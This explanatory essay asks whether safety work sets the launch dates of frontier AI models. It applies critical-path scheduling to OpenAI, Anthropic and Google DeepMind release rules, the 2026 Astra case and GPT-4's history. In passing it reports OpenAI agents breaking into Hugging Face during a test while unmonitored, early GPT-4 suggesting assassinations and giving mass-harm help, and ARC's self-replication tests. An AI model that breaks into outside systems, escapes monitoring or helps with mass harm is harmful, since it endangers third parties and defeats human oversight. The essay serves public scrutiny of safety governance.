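# Does safety work ever set the launch date of a frontier AI model?

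## What would it mean for safety work to set a launch date?

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models and sell access to them. A model's launch date is the first day customers can use it. Before then, the developer does safety work, which includes testing the model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, fixing the faults that testers find, building safeguards, and deciding whether to approve the release. Developers say this work can hold back a release. Some former staff disagree, including Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI and wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products.

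Both claims are about causes, and the length of a phase is poor evidence for either. Months of safety testing don't delay a launch if the data centres that will run the model take longer still, but even a week of testing can delay it if it turns up a fault that the developer refuses to ship. Safety work set the launch date only if the model would have launched on a different day had the developer skipped that work.

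"Launch" can also mean either a general release, which is open to anyone, or a limited release, which is open only to users the developer selects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests and safeguards, describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Safety work could delay one release without delaying the other, so the two need separate dates.

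### The phases before launch

Pretraining is the first large training run, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting raw model has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable product. It must go through six more kinds of work before it reaches customers.

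| Phase | What the developer does | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Trains the raw model further, with worked examples, human ratings and automatically checked tasks, until it is usable | Pretraining |
| Safety testing | Probes for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and for bad behaviour, such as deception | A checkpoint (a saved version of the model); for final results, the finished model |
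| Repair | Retrains the model or changes its safeguards, then tests again | A fault that testers have found |
| Safeguards | Builds monitoring, access rules and misuse classifiers (separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) | A rough idea of what the model can do |
| Serving capacity | Secures the chips and software that will run the model for customers | An estimate of the model's size and of demand |
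| Announcement | Picks a day and prepares prices, documents and partners | Confidence that the model will be good enough |

Much of this work can run in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the stages of development often overlap, and that developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet the specification. Engineers can install chips while researchers are still training the model. Safeguards can also carry over from one model to the next. For example, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the safeguards it had already used for Claude Opus 5, so it had to build few new safeguards for that launch.

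Safety testing can start before post-training ends, but it can't finish before then. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and most of the results in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots. An earlier Anthropic system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, shows the same mixture in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, some from two partly trained snapshots and others from the final one. Early tests can warn of problems, but they can't clear the finished model because further training may change what it can do. Repair depends most on earlier steps, because developers have to find a fault before they can schedule its repair.

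### Critical path, slack and counterfactual delay

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In late 1956 the chemical company du Pont began to look into using computers to plan large engineering projects, which led to the critical path method. Kelley and Walker presented the method at a computing conference in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). The planner lists every job, identifies what comes immediately before it, what comes immediately after it, and what can run at the same time, and then gives each job a duration.

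From there the calculation is simple. A job can start once all the jobs it depends on have finished, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times. Working forwards gives the earliest possible completion of the whole project. Working backwards from the completion date gives the latest time at which each job can finish without pushing that date back. Kelley and Walker define a job's total float as

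$$\text{total float} = \text{latest finish} - \text{earliest start} - \text{duration}.$$

Slack is the more common name for total float. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as the time a job can slip before the delay affects the estimated finish date. A job with no slack is critical, and any delay to it delays the project by a comparable amount. The critical path is an unbroken chain of critical jobs from start to finish. It is also the longest chain of dependent jobs, so it determines the earliest possible completion date.

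The term "binding constraint" comes from linear programming, which finds the best value that a set of limits allows. A limit binds when easing it would improve the result. A companion paper, also titled *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, presents the critical-path method as a special kind of linear program. For a launch, the binding constraint is the task whose earlier completion would bring the launch forward.

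The most important quantity here is counterfactual delay, which is the actual launch date minus the date on which the model would have launched without the safety work. Construction experts estimate something very similar when a building is late and the parties dispute who should pay. AACE International's *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (2011), a guide from an association of cost engineers, includes a family of "subtractive" methods. The analyst rebuilds the schedule as it actually ran, with its dependencies, removes the disputed delay, and recalculates the completion date. A contractor who wants more time has to show that the delay affected the critical path, not just that they were busy or late.

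### A worked example

The following schedule is invented. Pretraining ends in week 0 and post-training ends in week 8. Safety testing runs from week 6 to week 9, with the first two weeks on checkpoints and the last week on the finished model. Serving capacity is ready in week 10, and the company plans its announcement for week 12.

The model can launch once all of these are in place. They are ready in weeks 8, 9, 10 and 12, so it launches in week 12. Without the safety testing, it would still launch in week 12, so the counterfactual delay is zero. Testing has three weeks of slack, because its last stage could finish in week 12 instead of week 9 without delaying the launch.

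However, the testers share those three weeks of slack with post-training. The final tests need the finished model, so if post-training ends two weeks late, in week 10, the tests end in week 11 and only one week of slack is left, even though the testing itself takes no longer than planned.

Now suppose that in week 9 the testers report a fault, and that repair and retesting take four weeks. Safety work ends in week 13, and the model launches then. The safety work lasted seven weeks, from week 6 to week 13, but delayed the launch by only one. During the other six weeks, the company was either still doing post-training or would have been waiting anyway. A press release could truthfully mention seven weeks of safety work, and readers could easily mistake that for a seven-week delay.

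The answer of one week depends on the announcement date, which may not have been a real constraint. If the company could have announced as soon as everything else was ready, the model would have launched in week 10 without safety work, so the same fault delayed the launch by three weeks. GAO's auditors ask schedulers to minimise and justify fixed dates for this sort of reason, and AACE International recommends that analysts replace a controlling date, where they can, with the activities and dependencies behind it. A conference, a rival's launch or a partner's contract might be holding the announcement at week 12.

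Caution about safety might also determine the announcement date. Suppose the planners could announce in week 12 but choose week 13, purely in case testing finds a fault. The testers then find nothing and finish in week 9. With four weeks of slack, testing appears not to have delayed the launch, yet the model launches a week later than it would have without any safety work. Expected delays are harder to see than actual ones because they are already included in the announcement date, and only the reasons behind the original plan would reveal them.

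(Kelley and Walker were aware that uncertain durations cause trouble. They could calculate a probability distribution for each job's earliest finish, but they found no satisfactory measure of how critical an uncertain job is, and called the difficulties partly philosophical. Safety testing is about as uncertain as a job gets, since its length depends on what it turns up.)

Safety work can also tie with another constraint. If safety work and the announcement both fall in week 12, neither has any slack, and both are critical in Kelley and Walker's sense. Finishing only one of them early would not move the launch, so neither alone is the binding constraint, and the two jointly set the date. Delay experts deal with a related problem called concurrent delay, which AACE International's guide covers in about a dozen pages.

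### When the date cannot move

In the example so far, the launch slips when the repair runs over. Suppose instead that the company will launch in week 12 whatever the testers find. The testers report the fault in week 9, leaving three weeks for four weeks of repair and retesting. Schedulers would say the work has a negative float of one week, which means, according to the consultancy Mosaic Projects, that the schedule cannot meet its current completion date.

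Something other than the date now has to change. Humphreys & Associates' *Schedule Assessment Guide*, a summary of GAO's advice, describes a schedule as the basis for trading off cost, time and scope. Kelley and Walker distinguish a job's normal duration, at which it costs least, from its crash duration, the shortest time in which extra money and people can get it done. If four weeks is the normal duration, the company might make up the missing week by paying for more engineers and computing power. If four weeks is already the crash duration, more money won't help, and the company has to reduce the scope, which for safety work means being less thorough. The engineers might fix the examples that the testers found but leave the underlying weakness, the testers might repeat only a third of the tests, or the managers might accept a risk that they would have rejected with another week.

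| Invented case | Safety work ends | Launch | Launch without safety work | Counterfactual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find no fault | Week 9 | Week 12 | Week 12 | None |
| Four-week fault, launch can slip | Week 13 | Week 13 | Week 12 | One week |
| Same fault, and the announcement could have come as early as week 10 | Week 13 | Week 13 | Week 10 | Three weeks |
| Same fault, launch fixed at week 12 | Week 12, one week short | Week 12 | Week 12 | None |

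The top and bottom rows have the same launch date and the same counterfactual delay. An outsider who sees only launch dates can't tell them apart, though the testers had time to spare in one and ran out of time in the other. A run of punctual launches is therefore weak evidence that safety work was easy to fit in, and equally weak evidence that companies cut it short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but a launch date alone won't show whether that happened.

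This also explains how a safety team and its managers can disagree in good faith. AACE International notes that a job can be critical in a subcontractor's own plan but have slack in the master schedule, or the reverse. A team with three weeks of tests to run and a three-week window has no slack in its own plan. Its managers, looking at the whole launch, see that chips or marketing will take longer and conclude that safety isn't delaying the launch.

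### Three ways in which safety work can bind

Safety work can delay a launch because the tests take a long time, because a finding closes a release gate, or because the work takes staff and compute from other phases. A release gate is a rule or decision that forbids launch until some stated condition holds. The three causes of delay call for different remedies and leave different evidence.

Long tests are probably the easiest cause of delay to fix. In the invented schedule, the final tests on the finished model could take up to four weeks instead of one without delaying the launch. A developer who wants to shorten this testing can hire more testers, automate more of the tests, or run more of them on checkpoints. These changes don't have to weaken the testing, although the developer would also be tempted to cut tests.

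A closed gate works differently, because even a few days of tests can lead to weeks of further work. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, the "Critical" threshold requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra, based on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test protections. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). It didn't say when Astra would otherwise have launched, so these dates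 don't show how far the safety work pushed back the launch.

Speeding up the tests would not have removed a gate like this. It might have helped in another way, by producing the finding earlier. In the invented schedule, if the testers had caught the four-week fault on a checkpoint in week 6, repair and retesting could have ended in week 10, and the launch would have gone ahead in week 12 with no delay. (This assumes that the repair could run alongside the rest of post-training, and that the fault was already visible in the unfinished model. Neither is guaranteed.)

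Delays caused by diverting staff and compute to safety work are the hardest to trace, because they appear in another part of the schedule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and monitoring for the company's research systems after a security incident. It reports that these measures took substantial engineering work, came at great cost, and delayed frontier research. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (the computing used to run a model rather than train it).

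As a rough calculation, suppose that all eight weeks of post-training in the invented schedule consisted of monitored inference, and that the company had no spare chips. A 20% overhead from monitoring would stretch those eight weeks to 9.6. This estimate is deliberately high, because part of training is spent adjusting the model rather than running inference. The final tests would then end in week 10.6, and the model would still launch in week 12. If the announcement could have come in week 10, the overhead would have delayed the launch by about four days. In either case, the records would show slow post-training, and anyone who looked only at the rows marked "safety" would miss the cause.

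Phases share secure systems as well as compute. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into its new secure systems before others, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. A team's place in such a queue can matter as much as how long its work takes.

### What counts as safety work?

All of these calculations require deciding which tasks to remove, and that is hard to do with post-training. The same training that reduces harmful answers also makes a model worth paying for. Anthropic describes the goal of post-training Claude Sonnet 5.5 as making it an effective assistant whose behaviour aligns with the values in the company's constitution for its models. Because a single training process serves this combined goal, nobody can assign some weeks of it to usefulness and the rest to safety.

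Individual behaviours also matter for both safety and usefulness. One misleading behaviour that Anthropic tests for is a model claiming to have finished a task it has not done. This is a failure of honesty that would worry a safety researcher, and a defect that any customer would complain about. OpenAI reported that Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope. That is an important safety result for a model that can hack, and it is also what a business wants from software that it leaves to work unattended. The filters, interfaces and connections that turn a model into a product serve both purposes too.

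The answer can depend on what counts as safety work. Suppose post-training in the invented schedule runs until week 13, so the final tests end and the model launches in week 14. If safety work means only the tests, the model could launch in week 13 without it, so the delay is one week. If safety work includes all of post-training, the only remaining constraint is the announcement in week 12, so the delay is two weeks. But no company would attempt a launch in week 12, because the product would be a raw model that hardly anyone could use.

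A workable rule for deciding whether training counts as safety work is to ask whether a developer indifferent to harm would have done it anyway. Such a developer would still teach a model to follow instructions and report its work accurately, so that training doesn't count. It would have much less reason to teach the model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its limits), up from 59% for the earlier model. That kind of training is a safeguard and counts as safety work, as does any retraining prompted by a safety finding.

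The rule isn't perfect. Even an indifferent developer would train some refusals to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The rule also undercounts safety work, because some alignment work is spread too thinly to isolate. OpenAI traces Astra's behaviour to measures ranging from changes in pretraining to more careful grading later on, and part of that work happened before week 0 of any schedule like the one above. Still, an undercount seems preferable to counting all of post-training, which would let a developer present the ordinary work of finishing a product as time given up for safety. When a company reports months of preparation before a release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, the total can include both safety work and ordinary product work.

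## Who can hold a launch back on safety grounds, and have they done so?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules that can stop a model from launching on safety grounds. These rules set conditions rather than a minimum time for safety work, so they delay a launch only if the model is dangerous enough to trigger a condition and the safeguards aren't ready.

### What the rules require before release

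OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model counts as "High" in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It promises not to launch a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

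Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels it has chosen in advance. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by expert testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, the panel also reads a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or ask for stronger safeguards or a more restricted release. Any of these steps might take a day or a month. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need few new ones, so the review should not usually hold a launch back.

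OpenAI came closest to promising a specific amount of testing time in May 2024, the month Leike left, when it wrote that it needed to add time for safety testing before major launches (OpenAI, 2024). It didn't say how much, and the 2025 framework sets no minimum.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second set of rules written to comply with Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. These rules cover smaller disasters than the first set, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A rule written to comply with a law is presumably harder to waive than a voluntary one, although OpenAI still judges what is acceptable.

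OpenAI's condition for Critical models stayed vague until shortly before Astra's release. In 2025 the company promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its worked examples covered only High models. It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before it did so. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, after its first warning about Astra. Two days before the release, it described the safeguards it required of a Critical model. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but a safety condition is a weaker check on a launch when the developer can write it with that launch in mind.

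Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including misuse classifiers and access controls. Launching such a model without them would break the policy, so the promise is still a condition of release, though Anthropic can usually meet it with safeguards it already has. The policy's time limits apply to risk reports and outside reviews, neither of which has to be finished before a launch. Anthropic publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months, not with each model, and when it seeks an outside review, it asks for comments within 30 days.

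Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can't go on general release until staff have argued that it is safe to release and a governance body has accepted their argument.

### What happens when a rival moves first

A company loses the most from a safety delay when a rival is already selling a similar product. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for this situation.

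Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that holding back a dangerous model prevents less harm once another is available elsewhere.

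Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared, and the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room. Being more protective than the rival is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. The promise to admit publicly to using the clause is more useful, because outsiders should at least find out if OpenAI does so.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's unilateral pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would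 lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning that the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A new Claude model that fell short of this could be the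 best in the world without triggering either commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic remains free to delay any launch. But the critics have some grounds for doubt in the rules, because a commitment that applies only when rivals are far behind or equally careful applies mostly when a delay would put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage.

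### OpenAI's new requirements of 2026

After the summer of 2026, OpenAI added gates at earlier stages. During a test that July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

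OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check every token (a fragment of text) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes further measures, including limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model itself. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test Astra's hacking ability before release.

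These requirements also set no fixed length for a pause. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed with paused work for "as long as it takes" to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, an aspiration, and was still writing the framework for them. By November, it was saying that a model must pass safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements slow down releases.

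A gate during training can delay a launch even if the finished model passes every test immediately and nobody refuses to approve its release. In the invented schedule, a four-week hold on post-training would push the end of the final tests from week 9 to week 13, and the launch from week 12 to week 13.

### Who decides

OpenAI and Anthropic divide the power to hold a launch as follows.

| Who | Role | Power over a launch |
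|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints | Recommends, but can't block |
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate | Head of the company | Makes the final decision and can accept remaining risks |
| OpenAI's board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Oversight | Can demand reports and reverse a decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Staff member in charge of the policy, and head of the company | Approve risk assessments and the launch plans that follow from them |
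| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust is an independent body that elects some directors | Must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |

Someone at each company can therefore stop a launch, but the default differs. OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its safety panel, and the launch then goes ahead unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for safety has to approve. That looks like a stronger check, although the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. (OpenAI and Microsoft have also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which matters for the launch of GPT-4.)

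Outsiders rarely learn how anyone has used these powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, reportedly declined in a late-2025 interview with the Associated Press to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. His refusal isn't evidence either way, because the committee could want to keep its business confidential whether or not it had stopped a launch.

### Why a gate might never seem to close

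OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's release, and in September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. For most launches, though, outsiders see no sign that a safety review held the model back. Perhaps every model passed, perhaps developers fixed faults early because they knew the review was coming, or perhaps the review has no power to stop a launch.

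The simplest explanation for OpenAI's earlier launches is that the models passed. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. If that was right, those launches never tested the gate. Test scores far below the thresholds would support this explanation, provided they were measured before the developer added safeguards and, preferably, repeated by outsiders.

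The thresholds would also have to stay fixed. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its riskier models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the relevant threats didn't require protection against such insiders. That may be correct, but meeting a requirement means less when the developer has just changed it.

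It is also plausible that developers repair faults early enough to avoid a late delay. OpenAI promises to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic counts this kind of pressure to act early as a past success of its policy. A gate could improve many models this way without ever delaying a launch, or the original plan could already include the delay, making it hard to see. To confirm that a gate led to early repair, an investigator would want dated records showing that testers found a fault on a checkpoint, that managers scheduled the repair because of the gate, and that the finished model then passed.

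If safety conditions don't constrain launches, the records should include a model that failed a condition and launched on time anyway, or a condition that managers relaxed after seeing the results. The most informative case is a model that crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Astra comes closest, and OpenAI's account of delaying it counts against the claim that the company's safety conditions never constrain a launch. But Astra came weeks after a widely reported break-in, when pressing ahead would have looked reckless, so it is weak evidence about launches that get less attention. GPT-6.1 Astra is also ambiguous. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users, and a company indifferent to harm might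 have made the same choice.

A run of launches in which no gate closes is weak evidence about whether the gates have force. Suppose a developer launches ten models, and each has a 10% chance of reaching the gate with a threshold crossed and its safeguards unready. A gate with force would stay open for all ten about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), while a gate with no force would always stay open, so ten launches without a closure favour "no force" by about three to one. If early repair cuts the chance to 2% per launch, a gate with force would stay open for all ten about 82% of the time, and the same record would be almost no evidence at all. These percentages are invented, and real launches aren't independent, but a gate that prompts developers to fix problems early will still close less often, which makes it harder to distinguish from a gate with no force.

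Records that could show whether safety concerns have held back a launch probably exist. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. To judge any one launch, an outsider would need to know what the group recommended, when it did so, and whether the leadership followed the recommendation.

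## Did safety work set the release date of GPT-4?

GPT-4 is the standard example for developers' claim that safety work delays model releases. OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that training finished in August 2022 and that the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. An earlier edition of the card gave the figure as eight months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times later contrasted GPT-4's six months of testing with the few days testers had for another model, o3.

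The actual gap between the end of training and the launch was about seven months. OpenAI began testing earlier checkpoints before the six months started, so the higher figure may include that work. "Finished training" must refer to pretraining, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's behaviour for months afterwards. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*).

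| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pretraining ends, and OpenAI starts to recruit outside testers |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India |
| Late November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its new Bing, which runs on an early GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs an internal adversarial test of the launch version |
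| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |

### What filled the months

OpenAI asked outside experts to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. They tested early versions first, then later ones with unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI tested again as it added protections. Some findings led directly to fixes. For example, OpenAI collected more training data to make the model refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals.

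In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, recalls that the early model would suggest assassinating leading AI researchers, by name, when he posed as an anti-AI radical. Late in the process, OpenAI gave him a version that it expected to refuse all unsafe requests, but that version still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch anyway, because he thought the good would far outweigh the harm. His account is good evidence that the testing found real problems and that OpenAI needed more time to fix them, but whether fixing them delayed the launch depends on what else was unfinished.

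OpenAI made the repairs during post-training. Human trainers wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward while training GPT-4 further. A separate reward came from a GPT-4 classifier, which used a written rubric to sort answers into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and also for answering harmless ones so that it wouldn't refuse too much.

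Rewards for safety and for general quality shaped the model in the same training, so not all of the six months can count as safety work. A developer indifferent to harm would have skipped much of the refusal training. The launch version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But such a developer would still have wanted a more accurate model, and OpenAI's work to reduce made-up facts raised GPT-4's accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks for popular misconceptions, from about 30% to about 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts.

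Post-training did little to improve the model's exam results, but the raw model was hard to use. Even the expert testers struggled with it, so OpenAI gave them a version trained to follow instructions. OpenAI would therefore have needed some months of post-training before any launch.

Other safety work probably added less time to the schedule. OpenAI trained new misuse classifiers for its monitoring and built automated tests to compare checkpoints, and could do both during post-training. It also used GPT-4 to produce training data and improve the classifiers, which it says sped up the safety work.

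### Testing that OpenAI left unfinished

OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release. The test may have come so late because the launch was waiting for safety work to finish, or because OpenAI had fixed the date and its engineers kept improving the model until the last moment.

At least one safety test was incomplete at launch. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC tested several early versions and found that they did this poorly. But it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

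OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge this risk reliably, but it launched GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. The early results may have made the risk seem low enough to accept.

### The forecasters' advice to wait

OpenAI also considered delay itself as a safety measure. It worried that releasing GPT-4 would intensify a race among developers, lower safety standards and bring forward more powerful AI, which it called "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to estimate how the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

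OpenAI reported no change to the launch date in response. Waiting another six months would have moved the launch to mid-September 2023. OpenAI did respond to the advice about publicity, writing that recent launches, probably including ChatGPT's, had shown the limits of a quiet approach when the public can easily try a new ability. It also called its forecasting methods experimental, which may be why it gave the result little weight.

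OpenAI didn't disclose when the forecasters gave their advice. It could have contributed to the wait that followed if they gave it in autumn 2022, but if they gave it in February 2023, OpenAI decided against waiting longer.

OpenAI's clearest claim that it chose to wait is in the same passage, where it says acceleration risk was "one of the reasons" it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. This suggests that OpenAI would have spent less time on that work if it hadn't been worried about racing. But OpenAI didn't give an earlier date when it could have launched, and it didn't separate this reason from the others.

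### Microsoft's early use of GPT-4

Microsoft had GPT-4 in a public product before OpenAI launched the model. Sam Altman appeared at Microsoft's event for the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Mollman, 2023), and Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the product. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Microsoft revealed that people in the Bing preview had been using an early version of GPT-4 for about five weeks. This was only a limited release, but it means OpenAI's safety work didn't determine when the public first encountered the model.

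OpenAI had reportedly wanted Microsoft to slow down. According to TechYes's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's team warned that releasing a chatbot based on the unreleased model too early was risky, and that fixing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, and within days users found that it could produce insults, lies and sulky replies. Microsoft then limited the length of its conversations.

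If the report is right, some people at OpenAI thought in early 2023 that the model needed more work before release. This supports OpenAI's account of the launch, although a company interested only in sales would also want to fix a chatbot that insulted customers.

Microsoft also tested the model in India before launching the new Bing. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and that the companies used them to review GPT-4. In June 2024, however, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that he had heard Microsoft ran the India tests in 2022 without the board's approval (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2024). According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

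In the NZ Herald's version of the story, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed the test. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. That could be true of the first tests and still leave out a later one that used GPT-4.

The India test was arguably GPT-4's first limited release, and it began without safety approval. It shows that one of the two companies could bypass the board while OpenAI was still working on the model's safety. It doesn't prove that the board would have let the main launch go ahead without approval, because a small test is a much weaker commitment than a general release.

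There is some evidence that the joint committee didn't approve everything put to it. *The Optimist*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, covers a dispute over three enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the India test. The directors could have stopped a launch, but the information they had was incomplete and partly false.

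### Would GPT-4 have launched earlier without the safety work?

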